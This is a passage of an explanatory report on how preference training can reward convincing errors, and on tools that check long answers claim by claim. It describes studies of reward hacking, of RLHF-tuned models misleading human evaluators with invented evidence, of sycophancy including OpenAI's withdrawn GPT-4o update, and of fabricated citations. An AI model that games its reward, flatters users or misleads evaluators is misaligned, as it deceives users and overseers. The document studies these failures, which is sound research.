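For truth, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Their introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The automatic grading shows how much depended on the wording of the input. These are the shares of answers that a trained grading model marked as both true and informative, for the largest models:

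| Input before the question | GPT-3 | GPT-3 fine-tuned on examples | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| An instruction to avoid myths and decline unless certain | 23% | 26% | 49% |
| Both | 24% | 21% | 32% |

Fine-tuning on example answers barely changed the scores, so most of the gain came with the later training. But the gain shrank from 44 percentage points to 8 when the input included both the samples and the instruction, partly because InstructGPT then declined to answer or hedged more often. The grader marked 61% of its answers with this input as true, but only about half of the true ones as informative.

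The instructions given to raters can also affect how the model answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

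### AI-generated labels and written rubrics

Since InstructGPT, developers have found ways to use fewer human judgments per answer. The most direct is to have a language model choose between answers in place of the rater. People write down criteria for a good answer, and the model applies them to as many pairs of answers as the developer wants. A well-known early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), which used a list of written principles to judge whether answers were harmful. The resulting labels can be used to train a reward model or in DPO, just as human labels can.

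General principles such as "be accurate" leave a lot to interpretation. Many recent projects instead calculate the reward from a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study on marking essays, uses weighted yes-or-no criteria. A rubric for the Kvarnholt question might give five points for naming her field, three for describing her research and two for clear writing. The ten-claim biography would get full marks despite its false claim about a medal. Adding a criterion such as "every award is real" helps only if the judge can tell whether the awards are real.

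Language models often write the rubrics too. For *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash read seven answers to each question, ranked from best to worst, and wrote three to five criteria weighted from 1 to 5. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics, produced sample answers and compared them in pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then judged each criterion during training, and GPT-4.1 graded the trained model's answers. A factual error that all of these models tend to accept could go undetected throughout.

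Combining several judges' scores removes some of the noise but, as with human raters, not the errors the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several leading models score each answer and trained a smaller judge on the median score for each criterion. *PaperGym* (2026) points out that with rubrics, every answer requires several calls to the judge, and the policy can exploit whatever the judge overlooks.

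It is unclear how widely companies rely on these methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers, but notes that the documentation is often incomplete. The criteria it lists for GLM-5's chat and role-playing data include creativity, expressiveness and coherence, which a judge can rate from the answer alone.

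*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of this kind of training. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning followed by GRPO. For tasks that were hard to check automatically, the model being trained scored answers against rubrics, in place of a conventional reward model, and DeepSeek trained it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this approach needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Finally, the company trained a single model to imitate more than ten of the specialists.

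The company describes the scoring as highly robust, but there is reason to be cautious about factual claims, because a model that makes up a medal for Kvarnholt may well rate that medal as correct when it scores the answer. Other developers still collect human preferences on a large scale, as Nvidia did in 2025.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need human judgments because a program can check the answer. It can compare the result of a maths problem with the known solution, or run a model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. *PaperGym* describes them as the dominant way of training models to reason.

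DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, made the approach widely known. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs its development from DeepSeek's own report. The researchers first trained R1-Zero with GRPO and simple rules that rewarded a correct result and the required format. A learned reward model is much easier to exploit than a rule that compares two numbers. The researchers avoided one because in large-scale training they had seen reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task.

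DeepSeek also tried rewarding the individual steps of a solution, but gave up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a given step was correct. Rewarding only the final result avoids both problems, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward.

### What still depends on people

Even verifiable rewards depend on human decisions. People must choose the problems and make sure that the solutions and tests are right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to check an answer doesn't determine "what to reward or by how much", since developers may also care about its style or length. For open-ended tasks, people write the principles, or at least the instructions a model follows to write them, and decide how to trade off qualities such as caution and helpfulness. They also supply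 the judgments used to evaluate AI judges. A model that serves as a judge has usually gone through preference training itself, so its judgments may reflect the habits of earlier raters.

A program can check some factual answers as it checks mathematical ones. If the developer has stored "1953" as the year of Kvarnholt's doctorate, the program can compare a model's answer with it. But a user who asks who Kvarnholt was gets ten claims in free wording, and no stored answer covers everything a model might say about her. Nor can the text be run to reveal errors, as code often can. The evidence lies outside the answer, and a judge model without access to it has to rely on what it learned in training, which is least reliable for obscure people like her.

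Researchers have built rewards by checking answers against outside evidence, but every claim in an answer adds to the work. If each of the 256,000 answers in InstructGPT's final training had contained ten claims, a checker would have had to find evidence for 2.56 million claims. A reward model needs only the text of an answer, so it can score it without looking anything up.

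## How training on approval can favour convincing errors

A reward model scores an answer from its text alone, and a hurried rater does much the same. Training on such scores can therefore make a chatbot more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain how this could happen by distinguishing three quantities.

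The developer wants correct answers. Whether an answer is correct depends on the evidence, and establishing this can take several experts with no time limit. Human approval is one person's verdict on an answer, usually reached in a few minutes. A reward model predicts that approval, and its prediction is called the learned reward. Training increases the learned reward because it is the only one of the three that is practical to calculate for hundreds of thousands of answers.

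It matters which of the three training uses, because they don't always rise and fall together. A model may find answers that score highly even though people dislike them. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier model that learned to write summaries from an automatic score and ended up with barely readable ones, a problem anyone would notice after reading a few.

The gap between approval and correctness is hard to spot. If raters trust confident answers, a reward model trained on their choices will score confident answers highly. A chatbot can then earn more reward and approval by sounding more confident, even if it is no more accurate. A developer who asks people how much they like the new version will conclude that the training worked.

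### A worked example

Suppose someone asks when Edda Kvarnholt completed her doctorate, and the reference model can give only two answers. It gives the correct year, 1953, in a plain sentence 60% of the time. Otherwise it gives 1949 and adds a polished account of her thesis. Raters like the polish and don't check the year, so the plain answer gets a reward of 1 and the polished one gets 2.

The starting shares and the reward gap are the same as for the biographies with and without the false medal, so the ideal policy shifts towards the wrong answer by the same amounts. The table also shows how the average reward changes.

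| β | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 40% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 83% | 1.83 |

The average reward rises as accuracy falls because the raters preferred the wrong answer. The optimisation works correctly, and the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people, using two tasks in which they could establish correctness independently. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

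The language models were small, with seven billion parameters each. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples and then applied PPO. For the reading test, they tried a specialised reward model, trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, however, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

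Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly or carelessly during practice. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

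| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. It includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the errors compared are on the same questions. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

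On the reading test, the evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. A few gullible people can't explain the result either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors with the tuned model.

The tuned model's errors were harder to find. Both versions made up evidence, but the untuned model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the tuned model backed its wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untuned model's errors were also easier to spot because it defended one option and then the other, while the tuned model argued consistently and its fallacies were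 subtler.

The tuned model's incorrect programs were harder to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

To check whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models that were rewarded for correct answers. These models got more answers right and misled evaluators far less often. On the reading test, this reward did not improve the arguments, which were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

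The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so evaluators could read only about a fifth of one in the time allowed. However, Wen and colleagues note that people who vote on public sites may spend only about a minute on a judgment.

### What the experiment's code revealed

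Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to build on this study but ended up disputing it. When they ran its code for the reading test, the tuned model picked the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check whether it had. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

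Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and told the language model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and instructions but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full passage made a large difference. Even without the full passage, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the model or instructions.

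The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether their model's remaining errors were more convincing. For programming, they point out that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test this. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this.

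People did accept these particular models' errors more often after tuning. That is weak evidence that a well-run RLHF process would produce such models, but better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. In a reading test, the developer can fix this by supplying the passage. For an obscure person like Kvarnholt, it may be the normal situation, because the model has little information about her and the reward model scores only the text. Neither study tested this kind of question.

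### Sycophancy

People can also like an error because it matches what they already believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear instead of what is accurate. If a user writes "I believe Kvarnholt won the Sundmark Medal", a sycophantic model confirms it, even if it would have answered a neutral question correctly.

An influential 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that RLHF-trained models from several families were sycophantic on tasks ranging from factual questions to ethical reasoning, according to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding from the same study that suggests a cause. When answers were equally truthful and otherwise similar, people were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs.

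Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who asked the question also judges the answers. They therefore expect training on users' own votes to produce more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' choices, though they haven't tested this.

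They measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user instead objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

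Next, they had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more answers made the model accept mistakes more often where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. A PPO-tuned version was also more sycophantic overall than one that had only been fine-tuned on examples. The average rewards come from answers written to order, which may differ from what a model would normally produce, but the averages correctly predicted the direction of the change.

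One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. If there are only two possible answers, one agreeing with the belief and one correcting it, this penalty is the amount by which the agreeing answer's reward is higher. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. It also requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, which is hard because an answer can support a belief by mentioning only some of the facts, and the model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

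A single mistaken suggestion is a mild test, because a model may correct a user once but give in when the user insists. Newer benchmarks such as *SPINE* (2026) apply pressure over several turns of a conversation.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

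OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

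The problem got through OpenAI's checks before release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured what users liked, and the model was giving them too much of that.

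This is the company's own account, and it includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of other changes, such as changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. The episode is evidence that users can approve of responses that don't serve their interests, but the account gives no figures for factual accuracy, so it doesn't show how many false statements resulted.

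It may also be weaker evidence about hired raters than about users. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they consider raters' feedback different in important ways. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as hallucination as possible reasons to block a release.

### Too much optimisation

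Training too strongly on a reward can make answers worse, even if the reward generally favours correct ones. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Reward models are unreliable on unusual answers, so a few of those answers will get much higher rewards than they deserve. The more strongly training favours high rewards, the more often the policy gives these overrated answers.

Suppose the reference model now has three answers to the question about Kvarnholt's doctorate. It gives the correct one 60% of the time (reward 1), a clumsy wrong one 39% of the time (reward 0) and a dazzling wrong one 1% of the time (reward 3). The wrong answers have an average reward of only 0.075, so the reward model appears to be working well. The ideal policy then looks like this:

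| β | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.87 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 2.96 |

Mild optimisation removes many clumsy errors, so accuracy improves. Stronger optimisation makes the dazzling error common, so accuracy falls. The average reward rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that rare answers with extreme rewards can cause this kind of reversal.

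Best-of-N has the same weakness. In this example, the highest-scoring of four answers is correct 94% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 is correct only 37% of the time, because a set of 100 probably includes the dazzling error.

The KL penalty is one defence. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated InstructGPT poorly without it (β = 0), which fits this pattern. But their raters could tell that those answers were worse. If the extra reward had come from convincing errors, the ratings might have stayed high, so a developer also needs a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on raters' impressions.

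### Longer answers and more citations

If raters treat length as a sign of thoroughness, a model can easily raise its reward by writing more. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues that used a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The language model trained with that reward model produced long answers of lower quality.

A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, even if the quality of each sentence stays the same. If every claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a ten-claim biography has a 35% chance of being free of errors, and a twenty-claim biography only 12%.

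Citations may have a similar appeal, since an invented one looks as good as a real one until someone checks it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations made the further-trained models fabricate much more, but generally not the others. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations. It rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they contained more citations.

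These results are consistent with training having rewarded the look of scholarship, but Naboulsi concludes only that this is possible. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they don't have. Before querying any model, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The further training also included fine-tuning on examples, so the overall increase can't be attributed to human preferences alone. An experiment that changes the reward during training would be needed to settle the matter. The fabrication rates may also be somewhat too high, because the model judge that looked up the citations failed to confirm some real ones.

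### When preference tuning improves accuracy

The same arithmetic applies when the correct answer gets the higher reward. If raters check the year of Kvarnholt's doctorate and the two rewards in the first example are swapped, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 80% with a β of 1, or to 92% with a β of 0.5.

Much of the evidence on errors also shows improvement. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models favoured correction on the other 60–70% of questions, and on those questions best-of-N made the model less sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues' model became much more accurate once both it and the reward model had the passage, although the reward model had learned from general human preferences. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on questions about common misconceptions, though how much better depended heavily on the wording of the input.

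In the first two cases, the reward favoured the correct answer, either because the evidence was available or because the reward model could recognise the mistake. The model's answers before tuning also matter, since Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that training changes little when the reference model almost always gives the same kind of answer. If it gave the wrong year for Kvarnholt's doctorate only 1% of the time, the polished answer's higher reward would raise that to about 7% with a β of 0.5, compared with 83% in the first example.

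A famous scientist's biography is therefore fairly safe from this effect, because the model's answers seldom vary on the main facts and some raters will notice a mistake. For someone as little known as Kvarnholt, the model may produce a true version in some answers and a false one in others, and raters who don't look her up will choose whichever reads better.

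## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A rater who judges the Kvarnholt biography as a whole may miss the false claim about a medal. A fact-checker is more likely to find it by splitting the biography into claims and comparing each one with evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this method that later systems build on. It scores an answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports, because a single verdict of right or wrong is not very informative for a long text. Even individual sentences often mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of them did in the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the study.

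### From a paragraph to a list of labels

After the first step, a checker would have the numbered list of ten claims about Kvarnholt. A chatbot would more likely write prose, such as "She studied at Uppsala University, completed her doctorate in 1949 and later directed a marine laboratory", and a language model would split that sentence into three claims.

Each claim then has to make sense without the rest of the answer. "She completed her doctorate in 1949" is useless as a search query, so the model replaces "she" with "Edda Kvarnholt". It also drops any claim that evidence couldn't settle, such as an opinion that Kvarnholt was an inspiration to young chemists.

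Next, the program looks for evidence, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or through a search engine. Many systems use only the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. A language model compares the claim with this evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided. A university record with the date 1953 contradicts the claim about the doctorate. The claim about the medal will probably be labeled undecided unless the search finds a full list of recipients.

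Many systems then merge "contradicted" and "undecided" into one label, "unsupported". Both of the biography's errors therefore count against it, but a true claim would too if the search found nothing about it.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

The last step is to add up the labels. Let T be the number of claims, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

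precision P = S/T

recall R_K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low, and 0 if no claim is supported. The table uses a K of 20 and assumes the checker labels every claim correctly.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Kvarnholt biography | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
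| "Edda Kvarnholt was a chemist" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A long, careless biography | 12 | 25 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Precision alone would rank the one-sentence answer first, although it says almost nothing. It also counts every claim equally, so a mistake about the lighthouse would lower the biography's score as much as the false medal does. Recall corrects for short answers, but it only counts supported claims, regardless of which facts they state. F1@K combines precision and recall into one score, so it doesn't show the balance between them. The careless biography contains 13 unsupported claims and gets the same score as the one with two.

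The choice of K can change a score greatly. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score on *LongFact*, a set of questions that call for long answers, at two settings: 95.0 out of 100 when K was 64 and 66.4 when K was 178. Some researchers set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they are comparing. Adding models that give longer answers can then lower another model's score, even if that model's answers stay the same.

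### FActScore's human labels

Min and colleagues tested the accuracy of three chatbots by asking them for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into facts, and freelancers hired through Upwork corrected the splits. Other freelancers then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. InstructGPT had a precision of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the study's labels are still commonly used to test automatic checkers.

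The labels cost $4 per biography, at rates of $15 to $25 an hour. At $20 an hour, that pays for 12 minutes of work, or about 20 seconds for each of the 35 facts in an average ChatGPT biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the chatbot.

Min and colleagues set out three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the first and third assumptions mostly hold there. Those two assumptions are much less likely to hold for an answer about the causes of a war.

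Min and colleagues also built an automatic version and reported an error of less than 2%. The error is the gap between the estimated score and the human score for a whole chatbot, so facts that the program wrongly accepts can cancel out facts that it wrongly rejects. The figure also depends on choosing the right variant for each chatbot. One variant was off by 0.4 percentage points for ChatGPT but 9.9 for PerplexityAI, while another was off by 0.8 for PerplexityAI but 6.8 for ChatGPT. A developer with a new model and no human labels wouldn't know which variant was more accurate.

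### SAFE and its comparison with people

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search to check answers on any subject. It also added a step that rewrites vague claims, another that drops irrelevant ones, and the F1@K score. This makes it thorough but slow, since a single claim can require eight calls to a language model and five searches.

Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE could label claims better than people. Its labels matched the human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. They also reported that SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the human labels.

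The human labels in this comparison came from Min and colleagues' freelancers, who judged whether English Wikipedia supported each fact. They were told to mark a fact "not supported" if it was true but missing from Wikipedia. SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could find such facts elsewhere on the web, so some of SAFE's 76 wins may come from its wider choice of sources. Others were probably real mistakes by the freelancers. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts from PerplexityAI that the freelancers had marked as unsupported, they found three labelling errors, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page.

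The researchers who built SAFE also judged the disagreements, and a panel that didn't know which label came from which side would have been more convincing. SAFE was wrong in 24 of the 100 disagreements they judged. If those are typical, it was wrong on about 7% of all the claims, in addition to any mistakes it shared with the freelancers. The comparison is good evidence that a program with web search can compete with hurried workers who have one source, but it is little evidence of how the program would compare with specialists who have time to check.

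The source used to check claims may affect an answer's total score less than it affects the verdicts on individual claims. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure and compared the results with the original's. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims per answer and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. But two checkers can report similar numbers of unsupported claims without flagging the same ones.

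### VeriScore and the problem of uncheckable claims

FActScore and SAFE try to turn everything in an answer into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that the claims SAFE extracted could include "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that outside sources could confirm. It uses the surrounding sentences to fill in names and other context during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

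Three annotators compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, though, because the annotators had to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which is supposed to remove claims not worth checking. They had found that this check sometimes removed good claims too.

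Annotators then labelled 320 of VeriScore's claims using the search results. They marked 55% as supported, 42% as undecided and less than 3% as contradicted. An "unsupported" label from VeriScore therefore usually means the search results were inconclusive. On the 50 claims that all three annotators labelled, they agreed completely 82% of the time.

Checking 400 answers with commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, so Song and colleagues also trained smaller open models to do the checking. VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 to score long answers. The section on training for accuracy discusses an October 2026 audit of VeriScore.

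### Faster and finer checking

VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) shortens this by searching for each sentence instead of each claim, and by training one model to extract and label all the claims in a single pass. The paper reports a speed-up of 6.6 times, but its average times per answer (104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore) give a speed-up of about 4.5.

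VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's labels, and its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. That correlation measures how well it imitates VeriScore, not how often either is right. In a small human check, the first author reviewed 401 claims from 21 answers and found that VeriFastScore had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

Rajendhran and colleagues also define recall differently, as T/K instead of S/K, so false claims count towards it. With a K of 20, the Kvarnholt biography would get an F1@K of 0.62. Adding two more false claims would raise that score to 0.63, whereas the score under the usual formula would fall from 0.53 to 0.50. A model trained on their formula could therefore raise its score by making things up.

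*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce another kind of waste, repeated searches. Four claims about the same laboratory, for example, may lead to four searches that return the same pages. EAVer is a single trained model that groups related claims and searches only if it is uncertain about at least one claim in the group. It then writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can use to check the whole group.

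Zheng and colleagues tested several systems on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of answers with human labels for each claim. Macro-F1 is the average of a system's scores for identifying supported claims and unsupported claims, and a perfect score is 100. The false positive rate here is the share of unsupported claims that the system accepted. The number of searches is an average over this test and another one.

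| System | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 65 | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 62 | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 61 | 50% | 19 |
| VeriFastScore | 65 | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 74 | 36% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72 | 42% | 0 |

EAVer did best with very few searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Its developers made the comparison, and they scored labels only for claims that a program could match to a human-written one. Claude's result is surprisingly good for a model without search, probably because many of the claims concern facts that a large model has already learned. That wouldn't help with claims about someone as obscure as Kvarnholt.

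Skipping searches is also risky when the model's confidence is misplaced. On the other test, EAVer's labels matched those of another program, VeriScore, for 85% of the claims EAVer was highly confident about, 67% of those with medium confidence and 80% of those with low confidence. Low confidence triggers a search, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims with unusual names lead to more precise queries.

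*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) scores a claim's core fact and its qualifiers separately. In the paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core fact is that France has 64.5 million people, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion. VeriScore treats the sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. Under TriQua, if only the year is wrong, the sentence gets two points out of three, and the result shows which part failed.

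On 157 of FActScore's ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with the human scores and were off by about eight percentage points on average, compared with about nine for VeriScore. Part of this small gain may be because the human labels also split the text finely. TriQua doesn't obviously save work, since it extracted 3,565 facts and VeriScore 3,567.

By contrast, *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole where possible. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. If the map is simple, a model checks the full sentence at once. Otherwise, the model checks the connections separately, and the system runs a new search for any that remain undecided.

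With GPT-4o-mini doing the checking, ElementCheck used 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore and 125 and 94 for SAFE. Wang and colleagues also compared ElementCheck's accuracy with VeriScore's on sentences that both systems had covered, using human labels from FaStFact-Bench. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight. In separating supported from unsupported sentences, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, a difference too small to favor either. When "contradicted" and "undecided" were separate labels, ElementCheck scored 57% and VeriScore 52%. ElementCheck's main advantages are therefore that it uses fewer model calls and searches and better distinguishes false statements from unconfirmed ones.

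### When splitting changes the answer

Any system that splits text into claims can skew the score at that step, before checking any evidence. Song and colleagues describe how SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best such museums worldwide. The first claim could hardly be false. If a checker split "She directed a marine laboratory" into three true claims in the same way, the Kvarnholt biography would have 10 supported claims out of 12, and its precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.83 without any change to the text.

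Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and a search engine can't identify who "his" refers to from that sentence alone. Adding context can change a claim's meaning. In an example from Rajendhran and colleagues, an answer mentioned that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore changed this to "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms", which the answer hadn't said, and then marked it as unsupported.

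The model that splits an answer into claims might correct an error as it does so. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how this could happen with a false birth date for Flaherty. If the model writes the correct date instead, the claim passes and the score doesn't count the original error. The same would happen if it changed Kvarnholt's 1949 to 1953. Huang suggests testing the list of claims before checking any facts. The claims should cover the whole original, each should follow from it, and none should repeat another.

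Even when an answer is split perfectly into small claims, checking each one can miss an error in how they fit together. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without learning whether one led to the other. Similarly, Kvarnholt wrote a textbook and directed a laboratory, but an answer could still be wrong to say that she got the job because of the textbook.

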